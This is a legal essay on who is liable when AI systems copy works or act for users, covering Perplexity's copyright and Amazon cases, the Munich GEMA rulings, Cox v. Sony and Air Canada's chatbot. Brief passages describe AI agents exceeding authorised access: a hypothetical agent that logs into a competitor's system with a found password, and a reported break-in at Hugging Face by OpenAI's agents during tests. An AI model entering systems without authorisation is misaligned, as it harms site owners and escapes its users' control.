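When an outsider selected the work and asked for the copy, the company running the system is usually not directly liable. When no outsider did either, automation doesn't protect the company, because its decision to run the system is the human act closest to the copying. This second point is partly an inference, since most of the leading cases involve hosts whose customers could be said to have made the copies, but the rulings on Google's thumbnails and Cablevision's temporary storage support it. Cases are harder when a user made some of the choices but perhaps not all, as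 in Polyvore's, where a user chose the picture but the software may have made more copies than the user wanted.

### Objections to the test

CoStar's main argument was that *Netcom* had been a stopgap until Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998. The Act created a *safe harbour*, under which a website that stores material for its users does not have to pay for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, including lacking knowledge of the infringement and removing material promptly after a proper notice. CoStar said that LoopNet now had to meet these conditions or pay. The Fourth Circuit disagreed because, under the Act, failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not weaken any other defence, including the defence that one did not infringe at all. It treated the safe harbour as a minimum of protection that Congress had added to existing law. That seems the better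 reading, since the provision is explicit.

BWP argued that *Aereo* had abolished the test. Judge Walker and the Ninth Circuit replied that the Supreme Court would hardly have discarded a well-established requirement without mentioning it. Their reply is sound, but *Aereo* still weakens the protection the test gives. Aereo's subscribers chose the programmes and started the transmissions, much as Cablevision's customers chose what to record, yet Aereo lost. The ruling concerned public performance, a separate right from copying, and the *Cablevision* court had already warned that the person who makes a recording is not necessarily the one who performs it. So a company that passes the test for its stored copies still has to ask who performed or displayed the work.

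A more basic complaint is that a company can build a business around copying and let its customers press the button. This was roughly Judge Chin's view of Cablevision. Judge Walker answered that the law can deal with such companies through *contributory infringement*, the liability of someone who knowingly helps another to infringe. That gives copyright owners weaker protection, because they have to prove things that direct infringement does not require. It also could not help the studios in that case, since they had given up any such claim.

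The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Perfect 10 Loses Copyright Suit Against USENET Service Provider*, on the trial ruling in *Giganews*, calls "volition" ambiguous and welcomes a reading closer to proximate causation. That reading helps, but judges must still decide which cause was important enough. The split over LoopNet shows that they can agree on the law and still disagree about who made the copy.

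The strongest argument for the test is one made by EFF (2017), the digital-rights organisation that had supported Giganews. It argues that without the test, hosts, email services and social networks would be directly liable for whatever their users did, and users' ability to communicate would suffer. The safe harbour partly addresses this concern, but a service that missed one of its conditions for an innocent reason would be strictly liable for every infringing file on its computers.

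### What changes when a person looks

A broker who uploaded a photograph to LoopNet first had to promise that they had the rights to it. A LoopNet employee then looked at the photograph to check that it showed commercial property and carried no obvious sign of someone else's copyright, such as a printed notice. If it passed, the employee clicked "accept" and it appeared on the site. This took "a few seconds". The company was adding about 250 listings with photographs a day, so at five seconds and one photograph each, the checks would have taken about twenty minutes a day.

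CoStar argued that the employee's click made LoopNet the copier. The majority disagreed and compared the employee to a guard at the door of a copy shop who turns away customers with obviously copyrighted books. The broker had already chosen the picture, and the employee could only block it. When CoStar complained about a photograph, LoopNet also marked the property and compared later uploads for it side by side with that photograph. The judges did not count this extra care against LoopNet, since CoStar had asked for it.

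Judge Gregory, dissenting, thought LoopNet's employee was an editor rather than a guard. He imagined a printed *LoopNet Magazine* whose intern glances at a reader's photograph of New York's Flatiron Building, fails to recognise it as a famous work by Edward Steichen, and publishes it. Nobody would excuse the magazine because the intern was quick or because a reader had sent the picture in. He agreed that LoopNet's text listings were passive because they appeared automatically, but no photograph could appear until an employee approved it. His argument about causation is strong, since the approval was necessary and was the last human act before publication. The majority's better point is that the employee was not looking for pictures LoopNet wanted.

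In *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc. et al*, people selected images for Digs, Zillow's home-design service, where users could search pictures of attractive rooms by features such as cost or colour. According to the trial court's order, an outside firm called Samasource supplied moderators who chose about 20,000 images for the launch, including 870 of VHT's, and tagged the features in each room to make the images searchable. Later, pictures that users saved joined a queue. Moderators reviewed only part of this queue, deciding which pictures to tag and add to the searchable collection.

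The jury found that Zillow had directly infringed all 28,125 of the VHT photographs at issue on Digs. The trial judge cut that number sharply, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with the cuts:

| VHT photographs on Digs | Number | Direct infringement? |
|---|---|---|
| Never displayed, not searchable | 20,415 | No |
| Never displayed, though moderators had made them searchable | 1,694 | No |
| Displayed because users saved them, not searchable | 2,093 | No |
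| Also in the group that users saved, but sent out by Zillow in an email | 1 | Yes |
| Selected and tagged by moderators, and displayed | 3,921 | Yes |

The rows add up to 28,124, one short of the jury's figure, and the appeals judges did not explain the difference. With either total, about 14% of the jury's finding survived.

Two rows show the limits of human review as a basis for liability. Moderators handled the 1,694 searchable photographs, but both sides agreed that Zillow never displayed them, and the judges would not treat making a picture available for display as displaying it. So a person's selection of a picture is not an infringement by itself. VHT also argued that the 2,093 pictures on users' boards infringed because a moderator might have picked them later. The judges said that this "defies logic", since only the users had made those pictures appear.

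Zillow did not appeal the finding that its moderators' work had caused the 3,921 infringements. It argued instead that its searchable collection was fair use, like a search engine, and lost. The Ninth Circuit described the finding with approval but did not have to decide whether it was right, so the finding is less settled than the rest of the judgment. It still fits the earlier cases well, because Zillow's moderators chose particular works for a new purpose, whereas LoopNet's staff let through what brokers had sent for their own listings.

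Choosing material and checking it can be hard to tell apart. LiveJournal hosted a celebrity-gossip forum whose moderators read every submission before it appeared and published only about a third of them. Most were volunteers, but a LiveJournal employee led them. Mavrix, a photo agency, sued over 20 of its pictures, and LiveJournal relied on the safe harbour, which covers material that a site stores "at the direction of a user". In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017) the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether LiveJournal had lost this protection. It sent the case back for findings on whether the moderators were LiveJournal's agents and whether they had gone beyond the limited checks that a host may make while publishing its users' posts. A site can therefore avoid direct infringement because its users supplied the pictures, but still risk losing the safe harbour if its moderators review them too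 closely.

CoStar had made a similar argument years before in the District of Maryland's *Costar Group Inc. v. Loopnet, Inc* (2001), when it claimed that LoopNet was permanently disqualified from the safe harbour because it reviewed photographs before storing them. The appeals judges did not have to rule on that, because they decided that LoopNet had not directly infringed.

### Whether it pays not to look

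Based on these cases, a cautious lawyer could advise a website to keep its staff away from users' uploads. Zillow would probably have avoided direct liability for the 3,921 photographs if it had left Digs entirely to its users. CoStar never disputed that LoopNet's unreviewed text listings were passive, but the dispute over photographs that staff had checked reached an appeals court, where one of the three judges voted against LoopNet. Careful moderation put LiveJournal's safe harbour in doubt, a problem that a forum publishing everything would not have had.

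But in these cases, choosing which material to publish counted more towards liability than looking at it. LoopNet's quick check for obvious infringement did not make it liable, and the judges thought the check served the aims of copyright law. The court counted in Zillow's favour that its software tracked how long it could use each picture, and that it promptly asked to see the licences when VHT complained. Liability is less certain when review falls between a check for forbidden material and an editor's judgement of quality, as the review by LiveJournal's moderators did. A website can reduce its risk by writing down the few grounds on which staff may reject an upload and not letting them rank or promote the rest.

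Refusing to look can also count against a company. Netcom admitted that it had not opened Erlich's postings after the copyright owners complained, and that the notices in them would have prompted it to investigate. The admission did not affect the direct infringement claim, but Judge Whyte treated it as evidence on whether Netcom knew enough to be liable for contributory infringement, and he refused to dismiss that claim before trial.

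A company that cannot attribute the copying to its users gains even less from having its staff avoid looking at the material. Google, not the public, decided to gather images for its search results, so it needed fair use to escape liability for displaying them. Google would still have gathered the images if no employee had opened them.

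## Applying the test to generative models and AI agents

Companies that build generative AI copy some material on their own initiative, as Google did when it gathered images for its search results. They also copy material while answering users, which is closer to what Cablevision did when customers ordered recordings. The volitional-conduct test can therefore produce different results for the two kinds of copying, even when one company does both. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity, the AI search company, over both kinds in December 2025. In its complaint, the Chicago Tribune (2025) alleges that Perplexity infringes by copying articles into its search index and feeding them to its products, and that its answers often reproduce or closely summarise the articles.

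### Copies for training and search

When a developer downloads web pages to train a model, no outsider has picked or requested those pages, just as when a search company fills its index. On the reasoning of the Google thumbnails case, the company that downloads the pages makes the copies. A developer that gets its data from a curator also makes copies when it downloads the dataset. All of these companies need permission or a defence such as fair use, even if nobody on their staff opened a page.

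Perplexity is not using the test to fight the input claims. In its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed in April, the company asks the judge to dismiss the claims about outputs and leaves the input claims for later. It disputes the input claims too, but it describes the alleged input copying as its own "volitional" acts and calls fair use the core issue in the claims that would remain.

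Some copies are made between input and output. Perplexity's "answer engine" uses retrieval-augmented generation. According to the newspapers, the system receives a question, retrieves related material, and passes both together to a language model, which writes the reply. If the system copies an article during retrieval, the user's question triggered that copy, but the user may never have heard of the article. The *Polyvore* judges left a similar question undecided, where the copying depended partly on the user's choice and partly on the software's.

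### Who presses the button

Perplexity argues that the user makes any copy that appears in an output, because no person does anything between the user's question and the answer. "The user presses the button and Perplexity's answer engine automatically executes," the company writes. It relies on *Cablevision* and says its position is stronger than the cable company's because its engine does much besides copying.

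The newspapers' examples help Perplexity. The prompts in them asked for an article's first five paragraphs, for "exact passages", or for the contents of a named article, and Perplexity suspects that the newspapers or their lawyers typed most of them. It calls such prompting "highly atypical". By its count, the complaints give specific examples for six registered Tribune works and five from the Times, while the Tribune is suing over 3,245 registrations and the Times over millions of works. On Perplexity's theory, some of those examples may not be infringements, because a newspaper does not infringe by copying its own article.

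The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity cannot blame users for what comes out of a system it built with copied news, as Moreno reports in *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs* (2026). MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes their filing, in which they allege that "Perplexity itself scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" the articles behind its answers and that it encourages users to "skip the links" and get their news from the answers instead.

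Garhart (2026), an intellectual-property lawyer, compares Perplexity with Cablevision in *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield*. He notes that Cablevision's customer asked for a particular programme and received a recording of it, whereas Perplexity's user asks a question and the system selects and generates the text. Perplexity decided to crawl the articles, keep them in usable form and generate replies from them, and Garhart thinks a court could find the volitional act in that design. He expects Perplexity's no-volition argument to fail at the early stage of the case but considers its later prospects uncertain.

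Designing a system cannot by itself make a company responsible for the copies, because Cablevision won even though it had designed a system that did nothing except copy. The fact that Perplexity supplied the articles doesn't help the newspapers much either, since Cablevision supplied the programmes. The newspapers have a better argument about selection. One of Perplexity's own sample questions is "How many bedrooms are in the White House?" A person who asks that has not picked an article. If the reply repeats a paragraph from the Times, software picked that paragraph under rules that Perplexity set.

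The four questions from the older cases give different results for different requests:

| What the user asks | Who selected the work | Likely direct infringer |
|---|---|---|
| To copy out an article that the user has pasted in | The user | The user |
| For the contents of a named article | The user | Disputed, but *Cablevision* favours the company |
| A factual question, and the answer repeats part of an article | The company's software | The company |
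| Something unrelated, and the model adds a memorised passage | Nobody, at the time of the request | The company |

These results are inferences from cases about recorders and websites, and a judge could reject any of them. Perplexity would object to the third and fourth because the user did ask for an answer. But its brief accepts that a company can be directly liable when its system copies without a user's request, and cites *MP3tunes*, the album-cover case, where the users had also made a request by choosing the songs. So the dispute is about how specific a request must be before the copy counts as the user's. If any question is enough, hardly any output could count as the company's. If the user must have asked for that particular work, Perplexity has a good defence to most of the newspapers' examples but a poor one to the ordinary use they say is widespread.

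Garhart points out that each work can carry damages of up to $150,000. He expected the newspapers to still have a claim against Perplexity for its users' infringements even if they lost on direct infringement, but the Supreme Court narrowed that kind of claim in *Cox v. Sony* the same month.

### What US courts have decided so far

Judge Loretta Preska, who is hearing both newspaper cases in New York, does not appear to have ruled on Perplexity's motions as of early December 2026. Perplexity quotes her 2019 ruling in *Lopez v. Bonanza.com*, which required more than "mere ownership" of a platform that other people use for illegal copying to establish liability. That ruling concerned copying by a platform's users, so it does not settle how she would treat a system that writes the text itself.

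Perplexity has made the same argument in other cases. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) describes its motion against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, and Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* describes a similar motion against CNN.

Another New York judge, Sidney Stein, held in December 2025 that claims over allegedly infringing ChatGPT outputs can survive a motion to dismiss, according to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) on Barry Sookman's blog. At that stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. As Perplexity points out, nobody had made the button argument to Stein, so his ruling did not reject it.

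Stein's earlier ruling in *New York Times v. Microsoft* (2025) concerned contributory infringement, which makes the user the direct infringer. The Times and the Tribune have pleaded that Perplexity made the copies or, in the alternative, that its users made them and Perplexity is liable for helping.

The most relevant US ruling concerns Quizlet, a study website. Thompson Coburn's *Education platform liability in the AI era* reports that Quizlet's users uploaded material and chose to run its AI tools on it, and that the court found this was not enough to establish volitional conduct by Quizlet. The law firm contrasts Quizlet with Course Hero, another education company, which removed the original owners' identifying details, added its own branding and sold access to the result. A jury found that Course Hero had acted on the material for its own commercial purposes. Quizlet's users are like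 the person in the table who pastes in an article, but Perplexity's users do not supply the newspapers' articles, so the ruling gives Perplexity limited help.

### Whether precautions should count

Jurors applying the older cases could easily reach opposite results on the same facts. Goranin proposes a jury instruction for generative AI. He treats volitional conduct as a form of proximate cause and examines how well the copy shop and photocopier analogies fit. He thinks the requirement helps frame the infringement question properly but does not decide a case alone, because fair use and secondary liability still matter. He also considers how a developer's precautions might bear on volitional conduct.

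It is not obvious that a developer's precautions should count, because care is no defence under strict liability. They fit the test better as evidence of what caused the copy. If a developer blocks long verbatim passages and a user still obtains a whole article by requesting it in fragments over dozens of prompts, the user's persistence explains the copy better than the developer's design does. If an unfiltered system prints the article in reply to an ordinary question, there is no such persistence to explain the copy.

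The risk is that jurors would ask whether the developer behaved reasonably. That would turn direct infringement into something like negligence and favor a developer whose excellent filter fails on an innocent prompt. Jurors might also hold a filter against the developer that installed it, as evidence of control over outputs, which was one of the things the *Giganews* judges looked for. *LoopNet* suggests that they shouldn't, since the majority in that case did not treat the company's quick check for infringing photographs as a reason to hold it liable.

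Ben Anderson, in an article for a New York University law journal, is more willing to judge the developer's conduct directly. He compares his proposal with the law on defectively designed products, but wants courts to consider the developer's continuing efforts as well as its fixed design choices. Courts could ask whether the developer attacked its own model to find weaknesses, filtered prompts and outputs, and cut off users who repeatedly infringed. They might even count it against a developer that it refused to let outside researchers study its models. Because tests and filters leave records, a court would have plenty to examine when no person saw the output. But Anderson's approach is an inquiry into fault, and it would change the law of direct infringement more than Goranin's use of precautions needs to.

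### The Munich rulings on ChatGPT and Suno

German judges have rejected the claim that the user made the copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, won two cases before the same chamber of the Munich District Court. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), the judges held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that OpenAI was responsible for the lyrics they produced in response to simple prompts. In *GEMA v. Suno* (July 2026), the judges extended this reasoning to music.

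Suno's service turns a short text prompt into a finished recording. Conventus Law describes how GEMA tested it with six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA entered only the lyrics, a style tag and the title, and repeated each prompt unchanged between 4 and 176 times until it got a match. Suno argued, much as Perplexity does, that the user was responsible for any resemblance, because GEMA had written 338 prompts containing full lyrics.

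The prompts supplied lyrics but no melody. The judges reasoned that lyrics affect where the stresses fall, but the same words could be set to entirely different music, so if the output had the original melody, it must have come from the model. They found that Suno had decisive influence over the melody through its training and infrastructure, and that users merely triggered the result. They also considered a German precedent resembling *Cablevision*, a Federal Court of Justice ruling on an internet radio recorder with which the user makes the copy. They held that Suno was not a mere recording device of that kind.

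The ruling depends on a distinction between open-ended prompts and "steering" prompts, which push the model towards a particular result by suggestion or evaluation. According to Conventus Law, this reasoning might not apply to a provider whose model memorises nothing, or produces infringing outputs only when a user steers it. A court would then have to treat the provider as an intermediary and ask whether it played a central role and acted with intent. Suno would have failed that test as well. The judges found that it played a central role because it controlled the model and the training data, and they inferred intent from its control over the algorithm, without requiring it to know of any particular song.

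A US judge might have seen GEMA's prompts differently. Anyone who types the title and all the words of "Daddy Cool" has arguably chosen that song, and under *Cablevision* the customer's choice of programme mattered. The Munich judges cared more about who supplied the melody than about who named the song. Their approach suits a model better than a rule about recorders does, because a recorder adds nothing to what it receives. But it does not clearly decide the newspaper cases. Someone who asks Perplexity for the first five paragraphs of a named article supplies none of the sentences, but plainly pushes the system towards a particular result.

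GEMA's repeated prompting is a weakness in its evidence, though the judges gave a reasonable answer. They held that running an identical prompt again does not steer the output, since the input, the model and the probabilities stay the same. That is right about who composed the melody, but the repetition matters more for how often ordinary users would receive a match. If a match comes once in 176 attempts, a person who tries once has about a 0.6% chance of getting one. The judges rejected one of GEMA's claims because users could not get the song whenever they chose. They upheld a broader claim of communicating the works to the public, noting that the service had drawn 2.2 million visitors in a single month of 2024.

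The chamber also held that the model itself contained copies of the six works, fixed in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on servers in Germany. A user has no part in making such a copy, so the button argument cannot apply. If US judges took the same view of parameters, developers would face claims that did not depend on any prompt. The Munich judges applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected its fair use defence, but they left open whether works fixed in parameters count as copies under US law. Suno can appeal.

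### An agent that shops on Amazon

Perplexity has had more success with this argument in a dispute over an agent. Its web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can search a shop and place orders for a user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome on Amazon.com. Amazon also wanted the Assistant to identify itself through a "user-agent string", a line of text that a browser sends to a website, so that Amazon could block it. Perplexity did not add this identification.

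Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal Act requires, among other things, that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent out of Amazon while the case continued. She thought Amazon had strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

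On 4 August three judges in the Ninth Circuit set that order aside. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) acknowledged there was little or no case law on attributing an AI agent's actions, then worked out who had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

The answer depended on how the Assistant operates. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the browser carries out on the site, so Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. Smith added that the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or an organisation, and that the Assistant is a tool. Following a Supreme Court definition, he took access to mean entering a computer system. On that definition, the user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's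 help, while Perplexity only received screenshots and sent instructions.

Amazon objected that the Assistant works autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it. He did not find Perplexity's preferred precedent a perfect match either, because it concerned a browser extension that passively collected data, and the Assistant does more.

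The *rule of lenity* also favoured Perplexity. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, so judges resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking in, its customers might be criminals too, for helping, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had intended to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an assistant.

The reasoning is persuasive about the customer's liability but less so about Perplexity's. The user decides to buy a kettle, but Perplexity's servers guide the Assistant through the site. Smith held only that sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering a computer. That is a fair reading of "access", but the Californian law also covers anyone who *causes* access. Smith addressed this in one paragraph, saying that the user was the relevant person there too. He did not explain why a company whose servers send the instructions does not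 cause access.

Unlike *Cablevision*, the ruling also makes the route of the messages important. Cablevision won even though the recordings were on its own disks, but in the Amazon case it mattered that the agent worked through the user's computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) advises developers that agents are riskier if they do not use the customer's machine as a relay. Two companies might therefore face different liability for agents given identical instructions if one agent runs in the customer's browser and the other in a company's data centre.

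Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place. Because that ruling concerned a preliminary order, the judges predicted that Amazon would probably lose these two claims but did not finally decide them.

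The Ninth Circuit's decision gives Perplexity little support against the newspapers. A New York court does not have to follow that court, and copyright owners in a civil claim do not face the rule of lenity that applied to the hacking statute. The facts are also less favourable to Perplexity. The newspapers say that its own crawlers copied their sites, and its system generates the text users receive. That connection is much more direct than the one between its servers and Amazon's.

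### When the user asks for less and the agent does more

Judge Smith left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry. He also said that the opinion reflected the technology described in the parties' filings and that legal understanding would change as agents became more sophisticated. His conclusion depends on a user having given the Assistant a task on Amazon.com, and the link between the user's instruction and the agent's actions weakens as agents receive broader instructions.

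A customer who tells a shopping agent to "buy this kettle on Amazon" has chosen the site and the product. One who says "keep the kitchen stocked" has chosen neither, although buying things from some shop is clearly part of the task. One who says "find me a cheaper supplier" may be surprised to learn that the agent logged in to a competitor's system with a password it found. It is hard to say that this third customer intentionally accessed the system. The agent is not a person under the statute, and on Smith's reasoning the company may not have accessed the system either. Taken literally, the ruling could mean that nobody broke the hacking law, despite the intrusion.

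A court could avoid that result by finding that the company controlled the agent. The evidence would come from the pipeline's records, especially those showing which computer contacted the site and whether anyone had told the company to stop. Control would be easier to show where there was no customer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, so OpenAI could not say that a user had sent them there. A prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intentionally accessed the computers, which is difficult when no employee knew about the break-in until later.

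Other claims do not depend on who accessed a computer. Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers, and Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. If the Assistant orders forty kettles instead of four, a court could find that the customer "accessed" the shop without deciding who should pay for the extra thirty-six.

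## Deciding who is liable for an act they did not perform

Perplexity's argument that the user pressed the button is a defense only against the accusation that Perplexity made the copy. A company can also be liable for something a customer did, or for something its software did that nobody asked for. Copyright, contract, negligence and product liability law all allow this in some circumstances, and California has recently passed a statute to make it easier. In each case the claimant must prove something else about the company, and claims often fail at that point.

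### Helping somebody else to infringe copyright

US courts recognise two kinds of *secondary liability*, meaning liability for an infringement somebody else committed. *Contributory* liability falls on a party that helps the infringer. *Vicarious* liability falls on a party that profits directly from the infringement and could have supervised the infringer, such as the owner of a dance hall whose band plays songs without a licence.

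For half a century, appeals courts held a company contributorily liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) traces that wording to a 1971 Second Circuit ruling. The rule gave copyright owners a reason to send notices, since a company that carried on after a notice could no longer claim it didn't know about the infringement. Netcom faced a contributory claim because it carried on after receiving one.

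The U.S. Supreme Court ended that approach in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to look for people sharing songs illegally. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, and a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. But Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement and awarded $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious finding because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld the contributory finding on the ground that supplying a service to people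 Cox knew would infringe was enough.

All nine justices sided with Cox in March 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that contributory liability requires proof that the provider meant customers to infringe with its service. A copyright owner can prove that intention in two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider encouraged infringement through specific acts. Grokster, for example, promoted its file-sharing software as a tool for infringing.
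- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder escaped liability in 1984 because people could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later.

Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough to make someone liable for another person's infringement. Justice Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act does not expressly impose such liability, and that the Court should not extend it beyond its own precedents.

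Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) explains that she thought the precedents left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also thought the majority had made the safe harbour for internet companies obsolete. An access provider qualifies for it partly by terminating repeat infringers, and has little reason to do so if serving them carries no liability. Thomas gave the reply CoStar had received in its case against LoopNet, that the safe harbour adds defences and does not create liability. Thomas has the better reading of the text, but Sotomayor is right about the incentives.

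The *Cox* ruling has already changed the AI cases. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a judge let music publishers pursue secondary liability claims against Anthropic in 2025, partly because they had plausibly alleged that it knowingly allowed its model Claude to output their lyrics. After *Cox*, that allegation would not be enough for contributory liability. Ritti and Whitford (2026) note in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* that the decision came just as another judge was allowing authors to add a contributory infringement claim to their case against Meta.

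The plaintiffs suing OpenAI dropped their claim that it had materially contributed to its users' infringements. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that in August the judge refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory infringement. *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the image generator Midjourney now argues that the film studios' contributory claim against it must fail because nothing shows that it encouraged users to infringe.

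Arnold & Porter expect future claims to rely on marketing, product design and internal messages. The newspapers suing Perplexity can cite its invitation to "skip the links". That evidence is weak, because the slogan encourages people to read an answer instead of an article, and an answer that reports the facts in new words may not infringe. The tailored-service theory is weaker still against a general assistant, which has obvious lawful uses. It might work against a model built only to reproduce one publisher's textbooks.

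### When only the user is left

Suppose a court fully accepts Perplexity's button argument, and a subscriber asks for the contents of a named article and receives most of it. Under the reasoning in *Cablevision*, the subscriber made the copy, so Perplexity is not a direct infringer. Because its service has many lawful uses, Perplexity is not a contributory infringer either unless it encouraged the copying, even if the newspaper has complained repeatedly. Only the subscriber can then be liable, and that liability is strict unless the copying was fair use.

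A person who reads one article at home may well have a good fair-use defence. If so, that output involves no direct infringement, and nobody can be secondarily liable for it. If the defence fails, the newspaper can sue potential readers one at a time, but Thomas himself acknowledged that pursuing individuals "does little to stem the tide".

*Cox* weakens one of the main arguments for the volitional-conduct test. Judge Walker had relied on contributory infringement to hold companies liable when they build a business around their customers' copying. In 2008, contributory infringement required knowledge plus a material contribution, which a copyright owner could often prove by sending a notice. A judge who dislikes the gap *Cox* leaves may now be more willing to find that the company made the copy itself. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony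 Music* (2026) suggests that enforcement may shift towards direct infringers, and in the AI cases copyright owners say that the direct infringer is the company.

The gap does not cover the copies that a developer makes for training, and it probably does not cover answers for which the company's software picked the article. Vicarious liability also remains available, since the Supreme Court declined to hear that part of the case. It requires neither knowledge nor intention, so it can apply to an output that nobody reviewed. An AI company can filter replies and close accounts, which makes it easier to show that it could have supervised its users. Direct profit is harder to show, because someone who pays a flat monthly fee pays the same whether or not they infringe. The copyright owner would have to show that the chance to obtain copied works attracted customers.

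An AI company also knows more than Cox did about what its users do. Thomas stressed that internet providers know little about how people use their connections and cannot directly control it. Sotomayor excused Cox because it knew which connection someone had used to infringe but not which person had done it. An AI company usually receives the account name and the exact request, and its own system writes the reply, so it would be more exposed to liability under her approach. But Thomas stated his rule for any service provider, and lower courts have to follow it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) found that only a handful of trial courts had applied the rule within three months, including in a case involving the chip maker NVIDIA. All of these were early rulings based only on the allegations.

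### Contracts and promises made by software

For decades, parties have been unable to escape a contract just because no person reviewed it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, is in force in every US state except New York, which has its own statute. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. To enforce the contract, a seller must show that one of the programs was acting for the buyer and that both sides had agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct.

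A sale made by a program normally binds whoever put the program to work, meaning the user or the deployer. The developer is not a party to the sale, and its terms of service usually limit what it owes the user.

The Act's drafters had simple programs in mind. Their official commentary compared an electronic agent to a tool, and the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also anticipated that artificial intelligence might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

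If a shopping agent orders forty kettles instead of four, section 14 is a good reason to think that a contract exists, and the customer then has to find a way out of it. The Act lets individuals cancel if they made a mistake while dealing with the other side's program, the program gave them no chance to correct it, and they promptly report the mistake and return the goods. This helps a customer who types 40 instead of 4 into a shop's website, but it fits badly when the customer's own agent got the number wrong.

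The customer would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Under the usual US rule, a party that made a mistake alone can escape the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop assistant might well question a household's order for forty kettles, but an automated shop has no assistant to notice it.

Singapore's highest court decided a similar case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange caused automated trades at about 250 times the market rate, in favour of B2C2, a trading firm. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they resulted from a mistake. Because programs have no knowledge of their own, the majority examined the state of mind of the programmer who had written B2C2's software. He had not known that the other side would be trading under a mistake, so the contracts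 stood and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing them. In the kettle case, that approach would favour the shop unless whoever set up its ordering system had foreseen such errors and meant to profit from them.

Software can also make a company liable without forming a contract, by giving a customer wrong information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but did not get the reduction.

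In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website and thought customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

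To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that its information was wrong, that it had been careless, and that relying on the information was reasonable and cost money. The tribunal easily found carelessness because Air Canada offered little evidence of any care. A company that could show thorough testing might do better. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind courts.

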